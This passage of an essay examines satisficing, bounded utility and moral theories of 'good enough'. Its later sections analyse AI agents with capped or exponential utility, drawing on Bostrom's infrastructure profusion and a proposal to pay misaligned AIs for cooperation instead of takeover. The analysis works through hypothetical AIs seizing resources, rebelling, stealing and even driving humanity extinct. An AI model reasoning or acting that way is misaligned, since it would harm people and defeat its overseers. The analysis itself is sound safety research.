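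Thorstad's own solution is to judge actions and ways of deliberating separately. Each is rational if no alternative to it has higher expected utility, so the two verdicts can differ. In his example, a traveler takes the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and ends up in a barely acceptable one near the top of her price range. Thorstad thinks her method may have been rational, because it saved her time and usually works well, but that booking the room was still a mistake.

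Simon held instead that behavior is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this hides mistakes like the traveler's. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick reasoning may be sensible most of the time, since checking everything would take too long. But if that made the resulting answers rational, this wrong answer would be rational too.

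Once we separate the levels, the question of when the seller should accept an offer has a correct answer even if nobody has worked out how long she should think about it. At higher levels, it may be best to do nothing, because the effort of deliberating about how to deliberate would outweigh any benefit. Thorstad adds that people may face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate about the rest.

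In the reservation-value example, a seller loses little by setting her threshold slightly too low. When each offer costs 0.02, the best threshold is 0.8 and the search is worth 0.8 on average. With a threshold of 0.7, it is worth about 0.783. The loss of 0.017 is less than the price of one more offer, so it would be foolish to pay for a market survey to correct the mistake. Guessing too high loses her more, since a threshold of 0.9 makes the search worth only 0.75. Schmidtz similarly points out that finding the best moment to stop comparing toothpaste brands could waste as much time as comparing them.

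She can't know that her mistake is small unless she already has some idea of the market. Without that, she can't use Thorstad's solution to choose a threshold. But the solution does mean that she can have a reasonable threshold without first justifying an endless series of others.

### Two models that begin with a target

In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) formalize satisficing without starting from search costs. They represent an aspiration level as a utility function that is close to 0 up to a threshold x₀ and close to 1 above it. A tolerance ε sets how far the function may depart from 0 and 1. They checked their theorems with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

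They show that if ε is less than 1/2, a utility function can have only one threshold. If it had two, its value at a point between them would have to be within ε of 1, because the point is above the lower threshold, and within ε of 0, because the point is below the higher one. This is impossible, since no number is less than 1/2 away from both 0 and 1.

This establishes when a threshold is unique, but not what it should be. Li and colleagues present the tolerance as a way to represent "soft" thresholds, with the example of a consumer who rates a product's quality out of 10. Her utility is 0.05 below a quality of 6 and 0.95 above 7, and rises linearly in between. They describe this as within 0.1 of a jump at 6.5, but at 6.5 her utility is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from both 0 and 1. Any function that meets their definition with a tolerance ε below 1/2 has to jump at its threshold. Whoever writes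 down the utility function has therefore already chosen the aspiration level.

The model also doesn't make an agent's demands moderate. A utility function that is exactly 0 up to a threshold just below 100 clips and 1 above it is the same all-or-nothing score that led the workshop's maximizer to seize the neighbor's machines.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that learns by trial and error, like someone choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Each option i gets the value

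Iᵢ = ρᵢ × (r̄ᵢ − S)

Here ρᵢ is the share of past tries that went to option i, r̄ᵢ is its average payoff so far, and S is the target. The agent always picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose one machine has had 80 percent of the tries and an average reward of 0.5, while another has had 20 percent and an average reward of 0.4. With a target of 0.45, their values are 0.04 and −0.01, so the agent stays with the first. With a target of 0.9, their values are −0.32 and −0.10, so the agent switches to the second, even though its average reward is lower. The agent therefore stays with a machine that meets its target and explores the one it has tried least when none does.

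Adding S to every value doesn't change which one is highest, and it turns the formula into a weighted average:

qᵢ = (1 − ρᵢ)S + ρᵢr̄ᵢ

This resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with an initial estimate and revises it as evidence comes in. Here the target serves as the initial estimate, so the agent treats an option it has barely tried as roughly as good as the target. If the agent abandons an option, that option's share of the tries shrinks and the agent's estimate of it drifts back toward the target. In one simulation with a target of 0.6, the estimate for a machine that paid off 20 percent of the time drifted back to 0.6.

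Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent chose among eight machines. Its target was 1.0, which was impossible to meet because no machine always paid. The agent never settled on a machine, and its losses relative to always playing the best one grew at a steady rate. It lost less when a second rule lowered the target in response to the payoffs.

That rule is an exact version of half of Simon's account, since the target can fall but can't rise above its starting point. But as evidence against the other machines builds up, the target falls toward the average payoff of the best machine found so far. The agent's demand is then not moderate, because it insists on the best it can find.

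In other simulations, the target was halfway between the true averages of the best and second-best machines. Only the best machine meets that target, so satisficing and maximizing pick the same one, and whoever sets the target must already know both averages. Shinriki and colleagues acknowledge that the target comes from outside their model and suggest linking it to the agent's survival, for instance through its energy budget. An animal that needs a certain amount of food to live through the night would then have a threshold that we could measure without watching it eat.

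## Settling for less when more is free

Search costs can explain why a house seller stops waiting for better offers, but not why she would turn down a better offer she already has. *We Are Optimizers* describes a seller named Moe who gets five offers at once, each 20 percent higher than the last. All the buyers will keep their word, and Moe cares only about the price. Moe takes the fourth offer because it is good enough. If the lowest offer is $100,000, that means taking $172,800 when $207,360 is available.

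Moe seems to have thrown away $34,560. But people often pass up smaller free improvements without seeming foolish, and some philosophers think this can be rational.

### Slote's snack and Pettit's objection

Michael Slote brought satisficing into moral philosophy in 1984. Thomas Hurka retells one of Slote's examples in *Satisficing and substantive values*. In it, you have had a good lunch and aren't hungry, but you aren't completely full. You would enjoy a chocolate bar or a soft drink, and you could get one nearby for free, but you don't bother. Slote also describes a fairy-tale hero who uses his wish on a pot of gold, and a homeowner who accepts a price that is good enough.

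Slote thinks these people may be moderate rather than mistaken, and he takes a similar view of morality. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, usually say that an act is right only if no alternative would do more good. Slote thinks an act can be right because it does enough good.

Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same journal volume, objecting that the moderate person has no reason to prefer the lesser option. She agrees that the other option is better, and whatever makes it better is also a reason to choose it. Moe turned down the third offer because the fourth pays more, but the fifth pays more still. If he says that extra money matters only up to $172,800, he needs a reason for choosing that threshold, and he can't find one in the prices.

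Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, reads Slote as accepting much of this. Slote agrees that we always have a reason to choose the best option, so the moderate person must have something to weigh against that reason. He answers that she doesn't need any more. This is convincing when we can tell what someone needs before she refuses anything. A nutritionist could say after your lunch that you won't need to eat until dinner. It is much harder to say how much money Moe needs. If "he doesn't need more than $172,800" only means that he is willing to stop there, then Slote has only renamed the threshold.

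Slote also argues that a choice can be rational without a justification that everyone would accept. Someone who believes moderation is a virtue is justified in being satisfied with modest wealth, but someone who loves money isn't. *We Are Optimizers* objects that this makes rationality trivial, because any choice is then rational for someone who finds it reasonable. A person going blind from overwork would be rational to keep chasing money, as long as she valued nothing else.

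The snack is a more persuasive example than Moe's sale, but it may also have unstated drawbacks, since you would have to get up and might regret the calories. Tenenbaum avoids this problem with two ice creams that cost the same and are equally fattening. He finds it hard to believe that you could reasonably choose the worse one just because it is good enough. But suppose you have bought the worse one, and on your way out you see the store restocking the better one. The store gives easy refunds, yet it seems fine to keep walking. We seem to sympathize with the person who settles only when we can point to some small inconvenience.

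### Two standards for "good enough"

If we are allowed to settle for enough, which options are acceptable depends on whether the threshold is absolute or comparative. Suppose we are trying to make someone happier. An absolute threshold might be 50 on some scale of happiness, and a comparative one might be 75 percent of the largest improvement we could make.

| Her happiness now | The best we could do | Absolute standard requires | Comparative standard requires |
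|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 | 75 |

The two standards agree in the first row. In the second, she will be miserable whatever we do, and the absolute standard requires us to do everything we can, as a maximizer would, but the comparative standard lets us stop at 25. In the third, she is already happy enough by the absolute standard, so it requires nothing of us, but the comparative standard still requires most of the available improvement.

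Hurka rejects the comparative standard for happiness because of cases like the one in the second row. If someone is in intense pain and you could relieve all of it without giving anything up, the standard permits you to relieve only some reasonable percentage. He finds the absolute standard much more attractive. Under it, we should help people who are miserable, but we have no duty to make a contented person ecstatic, and a bystander does nothing wrong if she doesn't fetch you a chocolate bar after lunch.

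Hurka doesn't think the absolute standard works for every kind of value. Suppose we have a duty to develop our talents for their own sake. Someone as gifted as Bach could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with very little effort, and an absolute standard would then excuse him from doing more. Hurka thinks this is backwards, since great talent seems to strengthen the duty if it changes it at all. In his view, a person can have enough happiness, morally speaking, but never enough achievement.

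This gives us a reason to expect a threshold for some goods and not for others, but it doesn't tell us where the threshold is. Hurka's evidence also consists of intuitions about when people may stop, so using his theory to explain those intuitions risks circularity. And he is mostly discussing what morality demands, while Pettit's complaint was that Moe has no reason to refuse the highest offer, not that he has a moral duty to take it.

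### Suzy and Mary

Tucker thinks people on both sides of this debate have confused two ways of choosing less than the best. In the first, Suzy doesn't care about getting as much as she can, and she sometimes rejects the better option because a good enough one gets her what she wants. In the second, Mary wants as much as she can get, but she sometimes takes less because getting more would conflict with something else she cares about, such as not violating somebody's rights.

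Tucker calls Suzy a satisficer and Mary a motivated submaximizer. He defines both terms for situations in which the agent knows all her options and how they rank. Mary aims at as much of some good as possible but chooses less because of a countervailing consideration (an independent reason against taking more). Suzy aims at a certain amount of the good purely for its own sake, and chooses a lesser option because she knows it provides that amount.

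The condition "purely for its own sake" excludes many people who look like Suzy. Someone might settle for a good-enough afternoon because she has found that chasing perfect afternoons makes her life worse. She might even form a habit of wanting good-enough afternoons for their own sake. But if she formed the habit to make her life go as well as possible, Tucker says she isn't satisficing.

Most defenses of satisficing actually defend choices like Mary's. Someone who helps her family at some cost to the general good, or who refuses to torture one person to benefit many, can still want the general good to be as great as possible. Tucker also groups with Mary a person whose genie will grant her any level of well-being she names. She has to name some level, but she could always have named a higher one, so there is no best option for her to reject. Slote's moderate person is closer to Mary too,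 because she weighs not needing more against the benefit of having it.

These countervailing considerations can explain how much Mary gives up. Suppose a duty not to lie justifies losing up to 10 units of some good, and a duty not to torture justifies losing up to 100. Mary would then be justified in giving up 50 units to avoid torturing someone, but not to avoid lying. We could say that what she has left is good enough in the first case and not in the second, even though the amount might be the same. As Tucker points out, the strength of the duty explains the difference, and "good enough" may add nothing to the explanation.

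*We Are Optimizers* would count Mary as an optimizer. It argues that any value that justifies taking a lesser option must make up the whole difference, so the option was not lesser after all. Tucker disagrees, because a consideration can affect which option we should choose without affecting how good the options are. Someone can think that torture would lead to the best outcome and still refuse to do it. On this view, Mary's restraint is real, and we can explain how far it goes without appealing to a threshold.

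### What Suzy really wants

Suzy is the more interesting case for explaining moderate choices with a threshold. Suppose she can have a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being or one with 9,000,001, and she takes the first. She explains that 9,000,000 units gets her what she really wants, which is at least 9,000,000 units.

This explanation needn't be circular. If Suzy has this aim, she should be disappointed when the most she can get is 8,000,000, and she should be willing to make sacrifices to reach 9,000,000 but not to go further. We could find her threshold from these facts and then use it to explain why she didn't insist on the extra unit. But if our only evidence is that she turned it down, appealing to "what she really wants" only repeats the fact we were trying to explain.

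Suzy's aim also avoids one objection to satisficing. The philosopher Michael Byron argues that it is incoherent to adopt an end and then choose a worse means to it when a better one is available. This is a fair criticism of someone who wants the best possible life and knowingly chooses a slightly worse one. It doesn't apply to Suzy, because she wants a life with at least 9,000,000 units and chooses one that has them.

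However, the better life would also have given her what she wanted, and Tucker agrees that she could coherently have chosen it. Her aim therefore explains why she chose 9,000,000 rather than 8,000,000, but not why she didn't choose 9,000,001. Explaining that takes something else, such as a habit of taking the first acceptable option or a coin flip.

The level of her threshold is also hard to explain. Suppose she wants 9,000,000 units because any more would make her complacent, and complacency would ruin her friendships. That would be a good explanation, but her aim would then serve a further purpose, so by Tucker's definition she would no longer be a satisficer. We therefore can't explain a satisficer's threshold by saying what she wants it for, though we could still look for causes in her upbringing or argue that 9,000,000 is the right amount to want.

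Tucker's defense of Suzy takes the second of these routes. It relies on a distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The pain of an operation requires you to avoid it unless you have a good enough reason to go ahead, such as saving your life. The pleasure of a snack might justify eating it without requiring you to, so that you could turn it down for no particular reason. Tucker proposes that the same good can provide both kinds of reason:

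- If an option is not good enough, the fact that another is better both justifies and requires choosing the better one, unless something weighs against it.
- If an option is good enough, the fact that another is better justifies choosing the better one but doesn't require it.

This answers Pettit directly. Suzy does have a reason to take the extra unit, but she may ignore it. Tucker says that Pettit's side has never shown that such reasons are impossible. He quotes Shelly Kagan, a prominent critic, as finding them "hard to imagine," which isn't much of an argument. But Tucker offers no positive argument that satisficing is ever appropriate either, and he calls the result a stalemate.

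Tucker suggests, for the purposes of his paper, that an option is good enough if the agent flourishes in it. This isn't circular if we can tell whether someone is flourishing without first deciding whether she may stop seeking more. A doctor and a few close friends might be able to judge this. But flourishing comes in degrees, and we would still have to explain why she may stop at one degree rather than another.

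### Ends that are vague or take a long time

Tenenbaum doesn't defend Suzy. His defense of satisficing concerns things that seem free each time we take them but are costly in total.

At any given moment, his marathon runner would rather sing than run, but if she always acts on that preference, she will never be ready for the marathon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats this as a common kind of problem, in which each choice seems to serve someone well but the series of choices serves her badly.

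Tenenbaum's solution is to judge her from two perspectives. At any moment, she may do what she most prefers, but she may also go for a run instead. Over the whole period, she must run often enough. She can therefore fail without making an irrational choice at any one moment. The same is true of someone who enjoys rich food and wants to stay healthy. One more bite never makes a difference to his health, but he will damage it if he always takes the next bite he would enjoy. If he never takes it, he gives up pleasures he could have had while staying healthy. A reasonable person enjoys the food for a while and then stops.

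Tenenbaum suggests, as a rough rule, choosing an option that is an acceptable way of pursuing one end and doesn't prevent you from pursuing your others acceptably. Whether this is circular depends on what makes a way of pursuing an end acceptable. For the marathon, that depends mostly on facts other than the runner's habits. She has to cover 26.2 miles on foot in a reasonable time. A coach who knew her fitness could estimate how much training she needs, and might say she has little chance of finishing on less than about five hours a week. If she has 20 free hours a week, that leaves about 15 for singing.

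Whenever she stops singing, she has sung, so nothing about singing determines how much is enough. Suppose she gives up running and takes up painting. Her ends are now enough singing for someone who also paints, and enough painting for someone who also sings. Each end is defined in terms of the other, and a week with 2 hours of singing and 18 of painting fits them about as well as a week with the numbers reversed. Tenenbaum accepts this, saying that when ends conflict, instrumental rationality (the part of rationality concerned with taking the means to our ends) requires us to revise them but doesn't determine how.

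His account therefore explains why someone with several ends has to stop pursuing each one at some point. It can explain roughly where she stops if one of her ends has requirements of its own. Otherwise, where she stops depends on how she chose to divide her time. The account doesn't apply to Moe, who has one end and makes one choice.

### Already on the Riviera

Greenspan thinks that whether we can reasonably settle for less depends on when we make the choice. Someone planning next summer's vacation who decides that Rome would be better than the Riviera should choose Rome. But someone already enjoying her vacation on the Riviera can reasonably turn down an offer to move, even if she admits that she would have a better time in Rome. She is already satisfied enough that more would be nice but isn't necessary.

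To test this idea, we must remove the lost day and the hassle that let *We Are Optimizers* count staying as optimal. Suppose a day in Rome is still worth 12 and a day on the Riviera 10, but she can get to Rome instantly. With seven days left, staying gives her 14 fewer units of enjoyment. If she is still free to stay, it is because she is already on the Riviera. A traveler choosing between the same two weeks from a brochure would have to pick Rome.

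This part of the explanation isn't circular, because we can find out where she is without seeing what she chooses. We could also ask her whether she is content before anyone mentions Rome. The theory also predicts that she will be more willing to settle after she has arrived than when she was planning the trip.

Many people would probably behave this way, but psychologists regard favoring whatever we already have as a bias, called status quo bias. Greenspan needs to show that being settled gives the traveler a reason to stay as well as a tendency to. She could say that moving would disrupt a pleasant frame of mind, but that is a drawback of moving, which makes the traveler's case the same as Mary's. If she says only that the Riviera is satisfying enough, she still has to explain how much satisfaction is adequate. It could be 10 units a day or 6, and when the traveler chooses doesn't determine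 which.

Moe can't use this defense in any case. He is comparing offers before accepting any, so he is in the same position as the traveler with the brochure.

### Having enough

In his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Harry Frankfurt argues that it doesn't matter morally whether some people have more money than others, as long as everyone has enough. He says a person has enough money if she is content, or if it is reasonable for her to be content, with having no more than she has.

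The two halves of this definition have different problems. Suppose we say that a woman doesn't try to earn more because she is content with her salary. If being content just means not trying to earn more, we have explained nothing. We can avoid this by treating contentment as a state of mind that we could recognize in other ways, such as by noticing that she rarely thinks about money and doesn't envy her richer friends.

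But people can be content with too little. Frankfurt recognized that someone might lower her hopes out of discouragement or to avoid frustration, which is why it matters whether her contentment is reasonable. But if "enough" means an amount with which it is reasonable to be content, it is circular to say that her contentment is reasonable because she has enough.

Frankfurt avoids this circle by saying that a person has enough money when she can't reasonably blame a lack of money for whatever is distressing or unsatisfying about her life. Suppose two women earn $60,000 a year and both sleep badly. One has a noisy apartment and can't afford to move, while the other is grieving for her brother. The first doesn't have enough money, and the second may well have enough. We can tell this from what is wrong in their lives, without asking whether either is trying to earn more.

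I think this is the best of the three attempts to say where a threshold comes from, at least for money. It lets the threshold vary from person to person for reasons we can check. It is less useful for happiness itself, because asking whether more happiness would cure the causes of someone's unhappiness gets a trivial answer.

Frankfurt's account also doesn't solve the puzzle about free improvements, because it explains why people stop looking for more but not why they would refuse it. A woman who has enough money has little reason to work weekends for more. But if someone offers her an extra $34,560 with no conditions, she can take it even though she was content without it.

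### Preventing good for no reason

When satisficing is a theory of morality, someone other than the agent may lose out. Suppose you are reasonably content after lunch and a friend is bringing you a chocolate bar. A bystander knocks it out of your friend's hand and into a drain, leaving you as happy as you would have been if nobody had fetched it. If an act is permissible whenever its results are good enough, and your contentment is good enough, then the bystander did nothing wrong.

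Ben Bradley developed this objection in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006). Defenders of satisficing consequentialism wanted to excuse us from endless sacrifices for others. Bradley formulated several versions of the theory and argued that every one of them also permits people to go out of their way to prevent a better outcome for no reason.

Bradley argues that attempts to let people do less than the best only when doing the best would require a personal sacrifice also fail. Suppose the best thing you could do would cost you $1,000. If the rule then permits anything with good enough results, you could spend the same $1,000 on something that does less good, without sparing yourself any of the sacrifice. Even if we could fix the wording, the sacrifice would be a countervailing consideration, so we would be defending Mary again.

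Bradley complains that the satisficer has no reason to reject the best option. Tucker replies that nine million units of well-being are a very strong reason to choose a life that contains them, and that a reason to choose one life is also a reason to pass up the alternatives. He compares this with choosing whether to give 50 units of well-being to Joe or to Jack. The value of 50 units justifies helping either one, so it also justifies not helping the other.

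The comparison is less helpful than it looks. Joe's 50 units and Jack's 50 units are equally good, so it isn't surprising that we may choose either. The 9,000,000 units give us a reason to choose the lesser life over a miserable one, but not over the better one, because the better life contains everything that makes the lesser life worth choosing, plus one more unit. Tucker can reply that Suzy doesn't need such a reason, because the extra unit never required her to do anything. This reply depends on his distinction between requiring and justifying, which Bradley needn't accept.

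The reply is also more plausible for Suzy than for the bystander, because Suzy is giving up her own well-being. If we extend the principle to other people's well-being, and only the amount of it in each option matters, then destroying the chocolate bar is as acceptable as not fetching it. To say that the bystander acted wrongly, we could add a rule against taking things away from people. Tucker's principle is compatible with such a rule, but the threshold would no longer be a complete theory of what we may do.

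In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell changes the threshold to a level of effort. Roughly, he says that an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as anything else you could do without exceeding that level. On this view, knocking the chocolate away was wrong because the bystander could have kept still, which takes almost no effort and leads to a better result. Chappell takes the required level of effort from a separate theory about when people deserve blame. This isn't circular as long as that theory doesn't define blameworthy people as those who make less than the required effort.

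I find this the most convincing reply to Bradley, but it no longer defends the choice that made satisficing controversial, which is settling for less when more is free. Chappell's rule lets people stop helping when continuing would be hard, and requires them to help more whenever that takes no extra effort.

### Settling for a less reliable belief

Pils answers the charge of arbitrariness by letting the practical situation set the threshold, as in his example of the eggs in the fridge. He also says that his theory isn't a response to limited information. A method of forming beliefs can be justified even if the person knows another would do better, just as you may buy your mother a present while knowing you could have found one that would do more good.

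Part of Pils's argument helps explain why we would want a threshold below perfection. A rule that accepted only beliefs from sources that never make mistakes would avoid errors, but it would also exclude an enormous number of true beliefs. A less strict rule can therefore do better overall. Pils refers to an ideal threshold of reliability, and we can calculate one if we make some assumptions.

Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, having no belief is worth 0, and a false belief is worth −L, where L measures how bad the error would be. Believing a source that is right with probability p is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average. This is better than having no belief if

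p > L / (1 + L)

If an error is 19 times as bad as a true belief is good, the threshold is 95 percent, the figure Pils uses for the eggs. If important guests make the error 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99 percent. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from Pils. We can calculate these thresholds without looking at which sources people already trust, so they are neither circular nor arbitrary, provided we can measure how bad an error would be.

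But this calculation only shows which sources are better than nothing, not that we may use a 95 percent source when a 99 percent source is available. Pils says that a maximizing theory would also require us to use the most reliable source that passes, and that his theory satisfices because it doesn't. The effort of phoning her daughter can explain why the shopper relies on her grocery list. But if the daughter is standing in the kitchen and says the eggs are gone, the shopper can't defend believing the list by saying it was reliable enough.

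## Utility functions with an upper limit

Moe's choice would make sense if money above $172,800 were worth nothing to him. The fifth offer would then be no better to him than the fourth, and he wouldn't need a reason to turn it down. His utility function would be bounded, meaning that it has an upper limit. A bounded utility function either reaches its limit at some cap or keeps approaching it without reaching it.

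### A cap at 100 clips

The simplest cap is the workshop's all-or-nothing score, which is 1 for at least 100 clips and 0 for anything less. The maximizer still chose the raid under this score because the raid had a 0.999 chance of filling the order, even though the other 900 clips added nothing to its score.

The cap does remove the appeal of long shots. Suppose a sixth plan has a 1 percent chance of producing a million clips and otherwise produces none. It averages 10,000 clips, so an agent whose utility is the number of clips prefers it to every plan in the table. Under the cap, the plan scores 0.01, which is worse than the slow run. If the normal run were as reliable as the raid, the capped agent would be indifferent between them, and a small penalty for using electricity would be enough to make it choose the normal run.

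Plans are rarely equally reliable, and an agent can nearly always make success a little more certain. Arbital states the general condition: if for every plan there is a better one that takes one more erg of energy (a tiny amount), the agent has a reason to use up all the energy in the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's pink-car machine has this problem because its gains in probability shrink quickly but never reach zero, and it has no other use for the energy.

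In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that an agent whose utility has an upper limit might not stop after it has finished its task. Suppose someone asks for exactly one million paperclips, and the agent makes them. It could have miscounted, or its memory of making them could be false. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the argument with ten clips, where trying to become more certain that there are ten is always worth more to the agent than stopping. Bostrom calls the likely result "infrastructure profusion," in which the agent keeps building equipment to check its work.

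Suppose the agent starts with a doubt of one in a thousand, and each recount halves it. The first recount adds 0.0005 to its expected utility, the second 0.00025, and so on forever. If each recount also lowers its expected utility by 0.00001, the agent makes six and stops, because the seventh would add only 0.000008. As with the house seller, the agent stops because of this loss. A designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan above a certain probability, but that would be a different decision rule, and the cap would not be what stopped the agent.

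### A curve that levels off

A utility function can also approach its limit gradually. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AI systems to behave roughly as if they had the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects to receive, and α (alpha) sets how quickly the curve flattens. Utility is 0 at zero wealth and approaches 1 as wealth grows. With α at 0.01, every extra $69 halves the gap between utility and 1.

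| Wealth | Utility at α = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|
| $0 | 0 |
| $69 | 0.50 |
| $139 | 0.75 |
| $394 | 0.98 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |

This agent is risk-averse, so it will accept less money on average in return for more certainty. A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.316, the same as $38 for sure, so the agent prefers a sure $40 to the coin flip.

Economists call this curve constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's wealth has no effect on which gambles it accepts. If it already has w₀ dollars, the gap between each outcome's utility and 1 is multiplied by the same factor, e^(−αw₀), so the ranking of its options stays the same. With a million dollars, it would still choose $40 over the coin flip. Forethought acknowledges that people aren't like this, but considers it an advantage in an AI, which wouldn't accept riskier gambles as it got richer.

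### The price of cooperation

The proposal is meant for an AI that turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and will have nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to its resources, we would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate, even if it trusted us completely.

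Risk aversion alone doesn't make an agent's demands moderate. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth is risk-averse, but it would still demand a quarter of the universe. Its utility has no upper limit, so whatever we offer, a large enough prize would tempt it to rebel.

With the exponential curve, even unlimited wealth is worth only 1. A rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success therefore has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose the AI is slightly more confident that we will pay, and puts the chance at 51 percent. It cooperates in return for a payment x if

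0.51 × (1 − e^(−αx)) > 0.5

Dividing by 0.51 and rearranging gives e^(−αx) < 1/51, so

x > (ln 51)/α

At α = 0.01 the necessary payment is 100 ln 51, or about $393 (the report says about $394). If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, we could instead pay it about 10 cents a day. The necessary payment hardly depends on the size of the prize, since it falls by only 23 cents if a successful rebellion would bring in just $1,000.

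The chance of payment, p, and the chance that rebellion succeeds, s, matter much more. The AI needs a payment of more than (1/α) × ln(p/(p − s)).

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed at α = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | $81 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | $179 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | $393 |
| 0.501 | 0.50 | $622 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | no amount is enough |

### When more is certain

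An AI with this utility function would take the universe over $394 if it could have either for certain, because the curve never stops rising. It would also take $395 over $394, even though its willingness to settle for a 51 percent chance of $394 makes its demands seem very modest. If Moe had this utility function, he would accept the fifth offer.

The agent's moderation therefore depends on its odds of winning. Forethought concedes that an extremely powerful AI might be so confident of winning that no promise of payment could seem as reliable. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals or help with the research needed to make later systems safe.

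The same thing happens in the workshop. Suppose each plan reliably produces its expected number of clips, and the agent's utility follows the curve with α at 0.01 per clip. The normal run has a utility of 0.63, overtime 0.70 and the raid 0.99995, so the agent raids the neighbor. If the raid might fail and leave it with nothing, the agent prefers overtime when the raid's chance of success is below 70 percent. Raising α to 0.1 makes the agent so cautious that it prefers overtime even to a raid with a 99.9 percent chance of success.

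With the exponential curve, the agent still never chooses the normal run, because overtime produces 20 more clips and is just as certain. Nothing in the curve marks 100 clips as the place to stop. The cap at least includes the customer's number, although the agent responds to it by pursuing certainty.

### How to choose α

A higher α makes rebellion less attractive, but if α is too high, the AI can prefer a small, nearly certain theft to cooperating. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it. At α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing has 0.09. Once α is above about 0.07, the AI values the first $10 so highly that it steals.

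When α is very small, the limit is how much we can afford to pay the AI. At an α of 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles, so it values a coin flip for $2,001 at about $1,000. Getting it to cooperate rather than attempt the same rebellion would cost 10,000 times as much as before, or about $3.9 million, which is roughly $1,000 a day. The report argues that this could still be a bargain, because a day's work from a superintelligent AI would be worth far more.

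MacAskill and Thornley choose α to get the behavior they want, as the tenant sets her thermostat. But the range of α that works depends on facts outside the agent: how much it could steal, how likely it is to be caught and how much its employers can pay. That range is wide, so training could miss the intended α by a lot and still produce an AI whose cooperation we could buy.

Suppose an AI ultimately wants paperclips and knows that each dollar buys one. If it values every clip equally and does whatever it believes serves its goals best, it will be risk-neutral about money. Training it to be risk-averse about money must therefore change its goals, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that the goals would change, because an irrational or badly informed AI would do poorly in the rest of its training.

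If α for money follows from the AI's goal and a price, the explanation of its restraint is less circular, but the restraint is also less dependable. If the AI's utility for clips is 1 − e^(−0.01 × clips), then at a dollar per clip its α for money is 0.01. If the price falls to ten cents, its α for money rises to 0.1, and it starts stealing $10 even though its goal hasn't changed.

### Losses have no limit

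The exponential curve has an upper limit but no lower limit. At α = 0.01, a debt of $500 has a utility of −147, so the agent cares far more about avoiding that debt than about winning any amount of money.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. Its score is the number of blue clips minus the number of red, and its utility follows the same curve. An outcome with 2,000 red clips has a utility of about −485 million. Even a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome lowers expected utility by almost 5, while unlimited blue clips can add no more than 1. The AI would therefore turn down a near-certainty of any number of blue clips to avoid that risk.

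MacAskill and Thornley argue that an AI like this may still cooperate rather than seize power to prevent catastrophes, because it cares almost as much about making them less bad. If the AI spends $394 on 394 blue clips, the catastrophe with 2,000 red clips becomes only about a fiftieth as bad by its own measure. It would therefore prefer a 10.2 percent chance of reducing the catastrophe in this way to a 10 percent chance of preventing it altogether.

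However, the reply works only if the AI expects that it could still spend its payment if the catastrophe happens. The report admits that an AI whose only goal was human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a small risk of something worse. It therefore advises companies to pair this kind of risk aversion with following instructions within limits, rather than with maximizing welfare.

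### Would the agent keep this curve?

A sophisticated AI might decide that it would be better off without its risk aversion. Forethought argues that an agent with the exponential curve would prefer to keep it, a property called reflective stability. MacAskill and Thornley agree that giving up a 50 percent chance of the universe for a 51 percent chance of $394 seems unwise, but they don't see what would persuade the agent of this. The agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so nobody can get it to accept a series of trades that leaves it where it began but with less money.

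Repetition can make many risk-averse agents willing to gamble. The square-root agent, starting with nothing, prefers $40 to one coin flip for $100, but it prefers 100 such flips to $4,000 because the luck mostly evens out. If it expects many such choices, it has a reason to start gambling. Many copies of it, each facing a single flip, might agree to gamble for the same reason.

This doesn't happen with the exponential curve. One flip is worth $38 to the agent, and the values of independent gambles add up, so 100 flips are worth $3,800 and it still prefers the $4,000. This stable preference can look foolish to others, because the flips would bring in more than $4,000 about 97 percent of the time.

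Real systems can only approximate these calculations, so someone might still exploit them with clever trades. The report argues that changing the systems' preferences wouldn't fix this. It rules out the best-known reasons for abandoning a utility function with an upper limit, but doesn't prove that there are no others. The case is weaker for a rule that accepts any plan above a set level, because becoming a maximizer may itself be an acceptable plan.

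### Training it into a language model

Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, so they would have to train the model to be risk-averse. In practice, they can do this only with small gambles, while the choice that matters most has enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones.

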